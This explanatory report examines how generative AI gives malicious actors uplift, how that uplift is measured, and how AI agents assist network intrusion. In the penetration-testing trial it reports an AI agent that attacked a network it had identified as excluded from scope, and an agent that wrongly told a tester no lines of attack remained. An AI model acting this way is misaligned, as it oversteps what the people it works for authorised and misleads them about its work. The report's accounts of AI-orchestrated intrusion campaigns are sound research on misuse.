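# How generative AI helps malicious actors, from malicious code to attack planning

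## What does it mean to say that AI gives a malicious actor uplift?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The best known are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language, write programs and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most people use these systems for harmless work, but some use them for fraud, breaking into computer networks, propaganda or planning violence. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved capabilities that took minimal technical skill to use, such as faking a person's face or voice.

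Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with the other means available to them. Those other means are the baseline, which in most studies consists of a search engine and public information. A criminal's use of a model does not by itself show uplift. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a threatening letter might have written an equally good one alone.

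### A difference, not an answer

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety testing should measure whether a model adds to the harm its users can do, but has mostly checked whether the model ever produces dangerous content. Their criticism covers benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks or questions, studies in which people only rate a model's answers, and red teaming, in which people play the attacker to find out what a model will do. Red-teaming exercises usually stop once the harmful answer appears, and the write-ups rarely record what a motivated person could have managed with a web search. A transcript of a model explaining something dangerous therefore shows only that the model can produce that text. The text may be wrong, it may match the first page of search results, or the reader may be unable to use it.

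An experiment by Amazon researchers and outside specialists shows that expert-quality instruction from a model does not necessarily give a malicious actor much uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts produce written attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Some had a model, while others had only ordinary internet search. The specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. On one measure, expert-quality instruction appeared across the domains, but the team confirmed a material gain over search only in the radiological domain.

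Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10 percent of unaided people complete a task and 50 percent of aided people do, U is 5. A value of 1 means the model added nothing. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which the team treats as a sign of a wholly new capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same ratio for computer attacks, dividing the expected chance of success with AI by the chance without it.

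The ratio is easy to misread because a rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand also gives a U of 5. U can also drop below 1 if a confident wrong answer sends a beginner down a dead end that a textbook would have helped them avoid. The word "uplift" obscures that possibility. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" implies improvement, while the neutral term "treatment effect" can be positive, negative or zero.

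### Three definitions in use

The same paper found that leading organisations define "uplift" in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant changes from one version of a model to the next. Even definitions that focus on malicious use differ in what they measure.

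Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a threat report, an account of misuse that a company has seen and stopped. It defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Because this definition is based on what real actors did, a skilled state agency can show uplift as readily as a beginner. But investigators can't observe the same campaign without the model, so they have to estimate how much harm it would have caused.

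Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, measures uplift by how much more a model's response provides than a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. Nonsense scores zero, even if it is stated confidently. Graders can score thousands of answers this way without recruiting participants, but they learn nothing about what a reader would have done with an answer.

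Before releasing a model, Amazon measures what a person can do with its help. Its safety framework sets a threshold for CBRN weapons at "material uplift", beyond public research or tools, that would let someone who is not a subject expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objected that the company never said how much uplift is material. Gupta and colleagues have since interpreted "material" as statistically significant and of meaningful size, though "meaningful" is still open to argument. They are stricter about who counts as a non-expert, requiring participants in biology to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field.

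Whether AI gives uplift to a trained chemist by saving them a month's work depends on the definition. Anthropic's definition counts this as uplift because it includes speed. Under Tech Against Terrorism's, it is uplift only if the AI's answers went beyond what the chemist could have gathered from open sources in similar time. Amazon's excludes it because the chemist is an expert. This focus on non-experts is common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most published company thresholds for biology share a core criterion of significant help to people with limited scientific expertise, compared with other available resources. Some companies set further thresholds for experts. A company that does not can truthfully report no uplift without counting any help its AI gives experts, who start closest to success.

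### Capability, willingness, adoption and harm

Arguments about AI misuse often go wrong by treating evidence about one of four things as evidence about another: capability, willingness, adoption and harm. Capability is what a model can do without restrictions. Willingness is shorthand for whether the model gives help with its provider's training and safeguards in place. Adoption is whether malicious actors use it. Harm is whether anyone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

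Each can be present without the next. A model may be capable of helping but refuse, or agree to everything but know too little to be useful. Actors may also ignore a tool that would help them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) gives reasons why terrorists in particular might do so, as they have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. For example, the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a Swiss device made to remind motorists about parking meters. Adoption does not guarantee harm either, since a group can flood the internet with AI-generated propaganda that persuades nobody.

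The evidence is stronger for capability and willingness, which developers can test directly, than for adoption, which shows up mainly in incident records and company threat reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred independent experts, these sources rarely allow confident attribution for cyberattacks. A rise in attacks may come from AI or from something unrelated.

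How much a model's willingness to help matters depends on how the actor gets access to it. A closed model runs on systems its provider controls, so the provider can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that nobody can recall. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests, so its capability is a better guide to the risk than whether it refuses harmful requests when released. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

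An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. Its user therefore gains labour as well as knowledge, and does not need to understand every step. In most of the computer intrusions that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI executed or orchestrated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen.

### Who gains, and what

"Malicious actor" can mean anyone from a single angry person to a government ministry. A lone individual has little money and usually nobody to check their work. Criminal groups divide labour and seek profit. Armed groups have members to organise and supporters whose approval they need, which is one reason Glazzard and colleagues expect jihadist movements to be wary of using chatbots for scripture. States have staff and laboratories, and can wait longer for results.

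Company policies are often vague about which malicious actors they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several described no actor at all. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* at least separates states from non-state actors and high skill from low. RAND went further in its work on the theft of AI models and defined five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier is one competent person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Zhang argues that a test result means little unless one knows which actor the test imitated.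 A model that gives a state laboratory no uplift may still give a good deal to someone in RAND's second tier.

Novices and experts gain different things from a model. A novice doesn't know the steps of the task, what the terms mean, or which of two contradictory sources to believe. A model can supply much of this knowledge, but the novice is poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong. An expert already knows the basics, so gains speed, volume and help in neighbouring fields, and can discard the bad answers.

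It is not clear whether uplift is more dangerous for novices or for experts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 5 percent and an expert's from 40 to 60 percent. The novice's chance is multiplied by 5 and the expert's by only 1.5, but the expert gains 20 percentage points and the novice gains 4. The novices matter more only if there are many of them, or if experts seldom want to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the question as open for biological and chemical weapons. For computer attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* found no strong correlation in its models between an attacker's capability and the size of the uplift.

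Providers have had to design safeguards without a settled answer. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at material that might help novices. By September 2026, the company was also arguing that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals in computer intrusion. It cited a lone activist with stolen access keys who had kept up a campaign against several victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they show what some individuals can now do, but not what most of them do.

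### The objection that the information is already public

Many people doubt that chatbots give attackers much uplift, since models learn mostly from public text. They argue that any information an attacker can get from a model is already public, that a serious attacker can find it, and that getting it from a model instead of a search engine does not change what the attacker manages to do. If all three claims hold, uplift is close to zero, even when the chatbot transcript looks alarming.

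The facts a malicious actor needs are largely public, as the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges for biological and chemical weapons, but much less of the advice is. For example, a model can suggest why a particular person's attempt failed, which no published source explains. The same report finds that models can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally gain only by doing the work.

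Some serious attackers could find the material without a model, and for experts, finding it was never the hard part. Beginners have more trouble because the information is scattered across specialist literature, written in unfamiliar vocabulary and mixed with errors, and they can't search for a term they have never seen. Models combine the fragments and tailor the result to the person's aim and circumstances. The fact that information exists somewhere therefore doesn't establish a high baseline, meaning what a person could do without the model, unless that person could find and use it.

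The main dispute is over whether it matters how the information is delivered. One argument that it does is that a model can respond to a description of what went wrong, while a web page stays the same however badly its reader has misunderstood it. But models also invent things, as Glazzard and colleagues note, so a beginner could be either helped or misled. Another argument is that a chatbot can offer company and encouragement, which a search engine does not. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". This one case cannot show that the conversation changed what he did, and Glazzard and colleagues hold that technology is rarely the cause of radicalisation in itself.

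Sceptics mostly accept that AI saves malicious actors time. Glazzard and colleagues agree that models make research on targets quicker, but deny that this amounts to a new capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The remaining disagreement is over how much this efficiency matters. Broekaert and Clarke, writing on Islamic State for the Hudson Institute, think AI makes the likelier scenarios only moderately worse, but add that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. Saving time lets a fraudster contact more people and earn more, but it may make little difference to someone planning a single attack.

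Sceptics have a better argument that does not depend on the information being public: lack of information was never the main obstacle to a successful attempt. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and never demonstrated a serious operational capability. If people fail because they cannot make and deploy the weapon, better explanations help only to the extent that they make those steps easier. The argument is strong for weapons that someone must build but weak for crimes that consist of words or code.

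Much of this can be tested by comparing similar people doing the same tasks, some with the internet and some with the internet and a model. If the objection is correct and delivery makes no difference, the two groups should do equally well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found, according to Zhang's summary, that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with internet search alone. That is hard to reconcile with the objection, at least for answering difficult questions, though only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks. It also doesn't show whether better answers lead to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made the comparison in the laboratory, with 153 novices working alone on five tasks. The trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block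 dangerous exchanges, so it is better evidence of what the models can do than of whether they would refuse.

A laboratory trial is evidence against the objection if the group with the model completes more of the work. It supports the objection, but only for models of that generation, if the groups do equally well and the sample is large enough to rule out a worrying gap. Trials with volunteers cannot show what real offenders gain. To learn that, investigators would need case records of what an offender had tried before using a model, what changed afterwards and whether anyone was hurt as a result.

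## How is uplift measured, and what can each method show?

Researchers measure uplift with five kinds of evidence: benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies (experiments that compare people who have a model with similar people who do not), threat reports, and counts of incidents or losses. They cannot run the most direct test, which would be to recruit real offenders, give half of them a model and compare the damage. Benchmarks and red teaming test the model, while uplift studies test volunteers. Only threat reports and incident counts cover real offenders, and they include only those whose activity was noticed.

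### Benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Developers can easily repeat the test on each new model. Readers infer from the score how much the model would help a person, although no person took part in the test.

That inference can be wrong in either direction. On one molecular biology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models scored 49 percent on their own, while novices who used models scored 25 percent, so the novices didn't make full use of the help available. But many benchmarks put each question to the model only once, whereas a determined person can ask follow-up questions for hours and check one model's answers against another's.

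Low scores are especially hard to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, the testers may have prompted it badly, or a safeguard may have blocked the answer. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score doesn't separate inability from refusal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that would remove some of this ambiguity. Developers would state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance out of the model. If a company publishes only results with safeguards on, the model can look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

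### Red teaming

Red teamers test whether they can get a harmful answer out of a model and, sometimes, how much effort it takes. Gupta and colleagues value the method for "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities. One success shows that the model can produce the answer, but not how often other users would get it. A failure is weaker evidence, because a team with more time or a better idea might have succeeded.

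A success rate from red teaming describes only the testers and attempts in that exercise. If testers get through on 30 of 100 attempts, the 30 percent does not estimate the share of malicious users who would succeed. Having specialists grade the answers helps only with judging accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of Google, which asked experts to judge its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions.

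### The arithmetic of a human uplift study

Suppose researchers give 200 beginners the same task. They randomly assign 100 to use only the internet and the other 100 to use the internet and a model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. In this invented trial, 10 people succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it.

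Researchers commonly express the result as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio. The difference is one group's success rate minus the other's, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where odds are successes divided by failures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% range, 100 per group | 95% range, 15 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
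| Difference | 20% − 10% | 10 points | 0 to 20 points | −15 to 35 points |
| Ratio | 20% ÷ 10% | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.3 to 12 |
| Odds ratio | (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | 2.25 | 1 to 5 | 0.3 to 19 |

The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a range each time, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true value. Even with 100 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fourfold one.

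The last column assumes the same success rates in groups of 15. The range of uncertainty about the difference grows with the square root of the reduction in group size, so it becomes √(100 ÷ 15), or about 2.6, times as wide. Ten percent of 15 is 1.5, so a real trial might have one or two unaided successes. With three aided successes, the ratio would be 3 or 1.5, so one person's result can double it.

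Small trials also miss real effects. If the true success rates are 10 percent without AI and 20 percent with it, the aided group will do no better than the unaided group in about 30 percent of trials with 15 people per group, compared with about 3 percent of trials with 100 per group. In about a fifth of the small trials, nobody in the unaided group will succeed. If anyone in the aided group then succeeds, the uplift ratio is infinite, and chance alone makes the AI appear to provide a wholly new capability.

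Many uplift studies are small. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such experiments. The studies the interviewees discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

An odds ratio should not be read as a ratio of success rates. The two are close in the invented trial (2.25 and 2) only because success is rare. If 50 of 100 people succeeded unaided and 80 of 100 succeeded with the model, the ratio of success rates would be 1.6, but the odds would rise from 1 to 4, giving an odds ratio of 4. Reading that as "four times as likely to succeed" would imply an impossible success rate of 200 percent. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a medical example in which survival rises from 70 to 85 percent. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients are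 only 1.2 times as likely to survive. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns that this mistake is common in published research and makes effects look larger than they are.

In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices' accuracy in biology rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent when they used models. This is a large gain, with a ratio of success rates near three and a half. The finding that they were about four times as accurate comes from a figure of 4.16, which the paper prints beside a confidence interval for an odds ratio.

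The ratio of aided to unaided success rates has a ceiling. If 66 percent of people succeed without the model, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.5, however good the model is, so an easy task can hide a large benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided. But a very hard task leaves few successes to compare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that fewer than 7 percent of the unaided group finished the main sequence of tasks, when about 19 percent had been expected to. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

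Researchers disagree about how to design uplift studies. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold uplift. By a standard approximation, that takes about 30 people per group if success rises from 10 to 50 percent, but more than 450 if it rises from 1 to 5 percent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. It sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, which requires still larger groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose own study had ten participants, doubt that laboratory studies can reach useful statistical power. They would rather record in detail where each person got stuck.

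A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no uplift, whatever the sample size. With 15 people in each group, the invented trial would have found no significant difference, but it could not have ruled out a twelvefold increase. To support a claim of safety, researchers need to decide before the trial what the largest tolerable uplift is, then show that the true effect is probably smaller.

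### Design choices that move the result

Two teams can test the same model competently and report different amounts of uplift because they set up their trials differently.

Measured uplift depends partly on who counts as a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and half its participants came from biological fields. Background knowledge helps people both with and without a model, so it can push measured uplift up or down. Volunteers also differ from offenders in ways that no entry rule can fix, since they usually work for pay, under supervision and without fear of arrest.

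Measured uplift depends just as much on what the control group may use. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow only basic internet search, while others add specialist software or human experts. The more help the controls have, the less uplift a study can find. Even "internet only" has become hard to define, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. *LLM Novice Uplift* had its controls switch to a search view without these answers. That gives a clean comparison with having no AI, but real offenders already have older models. To find out what a new model adds, researchers would have to give the control group an older one.

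Controls may also cheat, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If they do, the groups' results move closer together and the trial understates uplift. Researchers block websites, issue restricted laptops and sometimes offer an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, 4 of the 76 controls reported some use of AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

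Researchers who test a model with its safeguards off measure how much it could help someone who had found a way past them. To learn what a user of the released product would get, they have to leave the safeguards on, and the result may change when the provider adjusts the filters. The two results can differ without either being wrong, because a model that gives substantial uplift without safeguards may refuse most such requests once released.

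Participants' skill with AI can change the result even when the model stays the same. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone completely new to AI might show little uplift, but could succeed after six months of learning to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* gave all participants a four-hour lesson before assigning them to groups. An offender who uses chatbots every day may be far more skilled than briefly trained volunteers, so a trial with such volunteers may understate how much that offender would gain.

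A study's time limit can raise or lower the uplift it measures. A short deadline favours the group with models, which gets answers quickly, but the other group may catch up if given longer. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, where the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, people with models kept improving on most tests while the controls hardly improved, so stopping earlier would have shown less uplift.

Some trials grade a written plan, and others grade a completed task. Plans are safer and quicker to test, and specialists can score them without knowing which participants had access to a model, as Amazon's specialists did. But models are good at writing fluent text that looks complete, so a plan can score well even if it wouldn't work. A completed task is better evidence, but for ethical reasons it has to be a harmless substitute for the real one, and it covers only one route to the goal. One researcher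 whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

### Why models change before the results appear

A large trial takes months to design, staff, run and grade, while developers update their models every few weeks. The sessions for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers gave participants access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so participants had several weeks with older models and only a short time with newer ones. The paper came out in February 2026.

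Providers can also change a model without renaming it. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the team had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". The earlier version was no longer available. If a provider makes such a change during a trial, participants who start late use a different product from those who finished early.

Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the next model, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new people. By then the public has had more practice with AI, so the repeat differs from the original in both the model and its users. An old trial that found no uplift is therefore weak evidence about a current model. A finding of uplift is more likely to still apply, since a newer model is unlikely to be less helpful unless its provider has tightened the safeguards.

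Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, β, from past trials and run a new one only when the formula predicted a worrying result. The idea is sensible, but it needs many comparable trials, and the existing ones differ in their tasks, participants and controls. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed had a more immediate request, which was for developers to keep fixed versions of their models available for the length of a study. One also proposed using staggered product launches as experiments, comparing people who get a new model early with those who get it later.

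### Threat reports

Unlike trials, threat reports describe people who really meant harm. Investigators at an AI company can see what an account asked for, what the model produced and sometimes what the user stole, and they infer from this how much the model contributed. The reports are good evidence that offenders use AI and of what they use it for, but they have no control group, and they include only offenders who remain after several stages of selection.

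Provider data cover only accounts that the provider has detected, so careful offenders are more likely to be missing, as are all those who run open-weight models on their own computers. Investigators also need enough information to describe a case. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, a subset chosen because there was enough detail to classify what the users had done. Companies then choose the interesting cases to publish as case studies, as Anthropic did in September 2026. These case studies will make the average offender look more sophisticated than he is, even though they omit anyone skilled enough to escape detection.

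Trends in these reports are particularly hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score and found that the share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of their year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection alone could produce a rise of this size. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk offenders and 500 higher-risk ones in each half-year. If the company first catches 20 percent of each group, it finds 200 low-risk accounts and 100 higher-risk ones, so 33 percent are higher-risk. If it then catches 50 percent of the higher-risk group and still 20 percent of the low-risk group, it finds 250 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share is now 56 percent, even though the mix of offenders has not changed.

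That may not be what happened, since Guru and colleagues also saw users ask for more help with work inside networks they had already entered, which suggests a real shift. But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts, so it is not conclusive.

Another problem is that the provider writes the report. A company has an interest in showing that it catches offenders, and perhaps that its models are powerful, and readers can seldom see the logs. Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of the account. Microsoft, for example, had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that appear in one of Anthropic's cases. Such confirmation shows that an attack took place, but not how much the model helped.

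### Incidents, losses and court cases

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news and public submissions. *Generative AI Misuse* also drew on media reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, leans towards visible or newsworthy events. A technical flaw may go unreported because the company quietly fixes it or never notices that someone exploited it.

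The bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, says that public interest in AI produces more reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. Its authors suspect that under-reporting is much the larger problem. Adding companies' own figures does not solve this problem, because a provider that spends more on detection finds more violations.

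Even a perfect count of AI-related frauds would mainly measure adoption. If twice as many fraudsters write their messages with a chatbot, the count may double without any additional victims. Financial losses are a closer measure of harm, but victims often cannot tell whether the fraudster used AI, and some would have paid even without it. Measuring uplift from losses therefore requires an estimate of what the losses would have been without AI.

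Court records can be much more detailed. Prosecutors may have a defendant's chat logs, searches and purchases in order, which is close to the before-and-after record that other methods lack. But these records cover only people who were caught and charged, which excludes most offenders who work for foreign governments and those who asked a chatbot for help and then gave up. Cases also reach court long after the events. Jaswant Singh Chail talked with his chatbot in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so even a complete record of their conversations would describe a much weaker system than people use now.

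## How much does AI help people who write malicious code and break into systems?

Breaking into a computer network takes several kinds of work. Intruders first research the target to learn which of its systems can be reached from the internet and who works there. They get in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in software, often with malicious code (malware) that someone has to write or adapt. The first machine they control is rarely the one they want, so they look for more passwords and move from one machine to the next. Then they copy data out and sort through it for anything they can sell, use for extortion or hand to a government.

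Nearly all of this work is reading, writing and coding, which suits language models. Intruders also learn quickly whether an attempt has worked, and they usually lose little more than time if it fails.

### What AI adds at each stage

AI can speed up research on a target, which is mostly reading. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an espionage group whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state hackers. The group used Claude to build target lists from public sources, and it scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. A patient person could have done the same work, but Claude saved the group time and let it cover more targets.

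Models write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. They also write malware, adapt it and work out why it fails. According to Aesop Academy (2026), 67.3 percent of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed had used AI to write malware or otherwise prepare an attack.

Moving around inside a network used to depend more on experience, because no two networks have the same layout. A model can read an unfamiliar system's settings and suggest where to go next. Anthropic found that the data thieves it investigated often did not understand the networks they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a long list of targets, and left the details to it. This kind of use appears to be growing. Aesop Academy reports that AI-assisted searches for accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9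 percent over the year that Guru and colleagues covered, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

Sorting stolen data can determine how useful it is to the thief. A stolen mailbox is of little use to a spy until someone has found the few messages that matter. The espionage group took hundreds of gigabytes of data, far more than a small team could read, and used AI to extract and organise it.

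### From coding assistant to agent

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. It expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improved versions of existing methods, and said AI helped attackers with research and deception. For most users, AI was then a coding assistant. A person asked for code, ran it, pasted back the error message and asked again, so the work went only as fast as that person could follow it.

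An agent can run code, read the error and try again without human input, and several agents can work on different targets at once. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state campaign that used agents this way. By September 2026, it had found this method in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. In a forecast to 2027, NCSC had judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems.

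Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, have made the same change. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all apparently in mainland China. In the previous year, 159 had used language models in this work. More than half of those users relied mainly on general coding agents, and fewer than one in ten on an ordinary chat window. Sixty mostly gave the AI a goal and let it choose the steps, although 46 of the 60 still had to intervene at times.

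Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in their skill at orchestration, the ability to set agents to work and coordinate them, rather than in technical skill. So far there is little evidence on how long orchestration takes to learn.

### Forty penetration testers, with and without AI

The best evidence on how much AI helps human attackers comes from a trial that Yu and colleagues ran alongside their survey. They recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration testing experience. They then randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same mock network. Only the network's outer section faced the internet, so participants had to break into it before they could reach the internal machines.

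The researchers used the recorded evidence to check every weakness that a tester reported. Experts then scored each genuine weakness from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine. The team also ran the same agent by itself for the same length of time.

| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
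| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Average number of genuine findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The assisted tester had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. Assisted testers also found weaknesses in more machines, an average of 5.7 against 2.55. The share of testers who reached an internal machine rose from 15 percent without assistance to 65 percent with it, so U, the uplift ratio from Vaccaro and colleagues, is about 4.3. That figure is very uncertain because each group had only 20 people. A rough 95 percent interval, treating the two groups as independent, is about 1.5 to 13.

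Testers who reached the internal network found weaknesses in about eight machines each, with or without AI. AI may still have helped after they got inside, because the three who got in without it were probably among the strongest in their group. If AI let a much larger and more ordinary set of testers match those three, it must have helped with the later work too.

A tester working without AI got the highest score. The unaided group also found 16 weaknesses that no assisted tester found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. Assisted testers tended to follow similar paths, and 12 of the 13 who reached the internal network went in through the same entry point. Two unaided testers got in by another route that no assisted tester used successfully, though only one assisted tester had the AI try it. Attackers who all use similar models may be easier for a company to predict, but a state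 agency with talented staff could combine AI assistance with unaided work.

The agent working alone scored higher than the average AI-assisted tester, but it didn't gain a foothold on any internal host. It stayed with one target that kept yielding findings but no way further in. A human tester who got stuck on the same target told the AI to try elsewhere and reached the internal network. The AI told another tester that no lines of attack were left, but the tester insisted on looking further and also reached the internal network. A third tester got much the same message, believed it and stopped. In this trial, people contributed mainly by deciding where to spend time.

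Assisted testers attacked systems they had no permission to touch 505 times, against 8 for the unaided group, although four people accounted for 87 percent of the 505. In one case the AI proposed an out-of-scope network and the tester selected it. The agent treated the selection as authorisation and carried on even after identifying the network as excluded by the original instructions. Attacking out-of-scope systems is a serious fault in a professional, whose client has consented only to a test of certain machines. It matters less for a criminal, who has no permitted scope, though needless activity gives defenders more chances to notice him.

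AI increased the number of mistakes in the testers' reports more than it increased the error rate. The experts rejected 25.5 percent of the findings claimed by testers who used AI and, by the published counts, about 19 percent of those claimed by testers who didn't.

The trial covered only one network and one model, and its participants already knew how to attack a network, so it shows that AI helps people with some skill but provides little evidence about novices. Yu and colleagues chose a model that rarely interrupted authorised testing with refusals, so the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it will agree to do. The extra spending on AI was only about 5 percent of the testers' pay, or roughly $7.50 each.

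### Agents on simulated networks

The lone agent's failure is weak evidence about what AI can do without people, because it was a single run of one model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests stronger models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In later tests, a newer version completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts. On both ranges, the models started with access to the network, so AISI was testing what they could do after the initial break-in.

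On 1 December 2026, AISI reported results on a much harder range, called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

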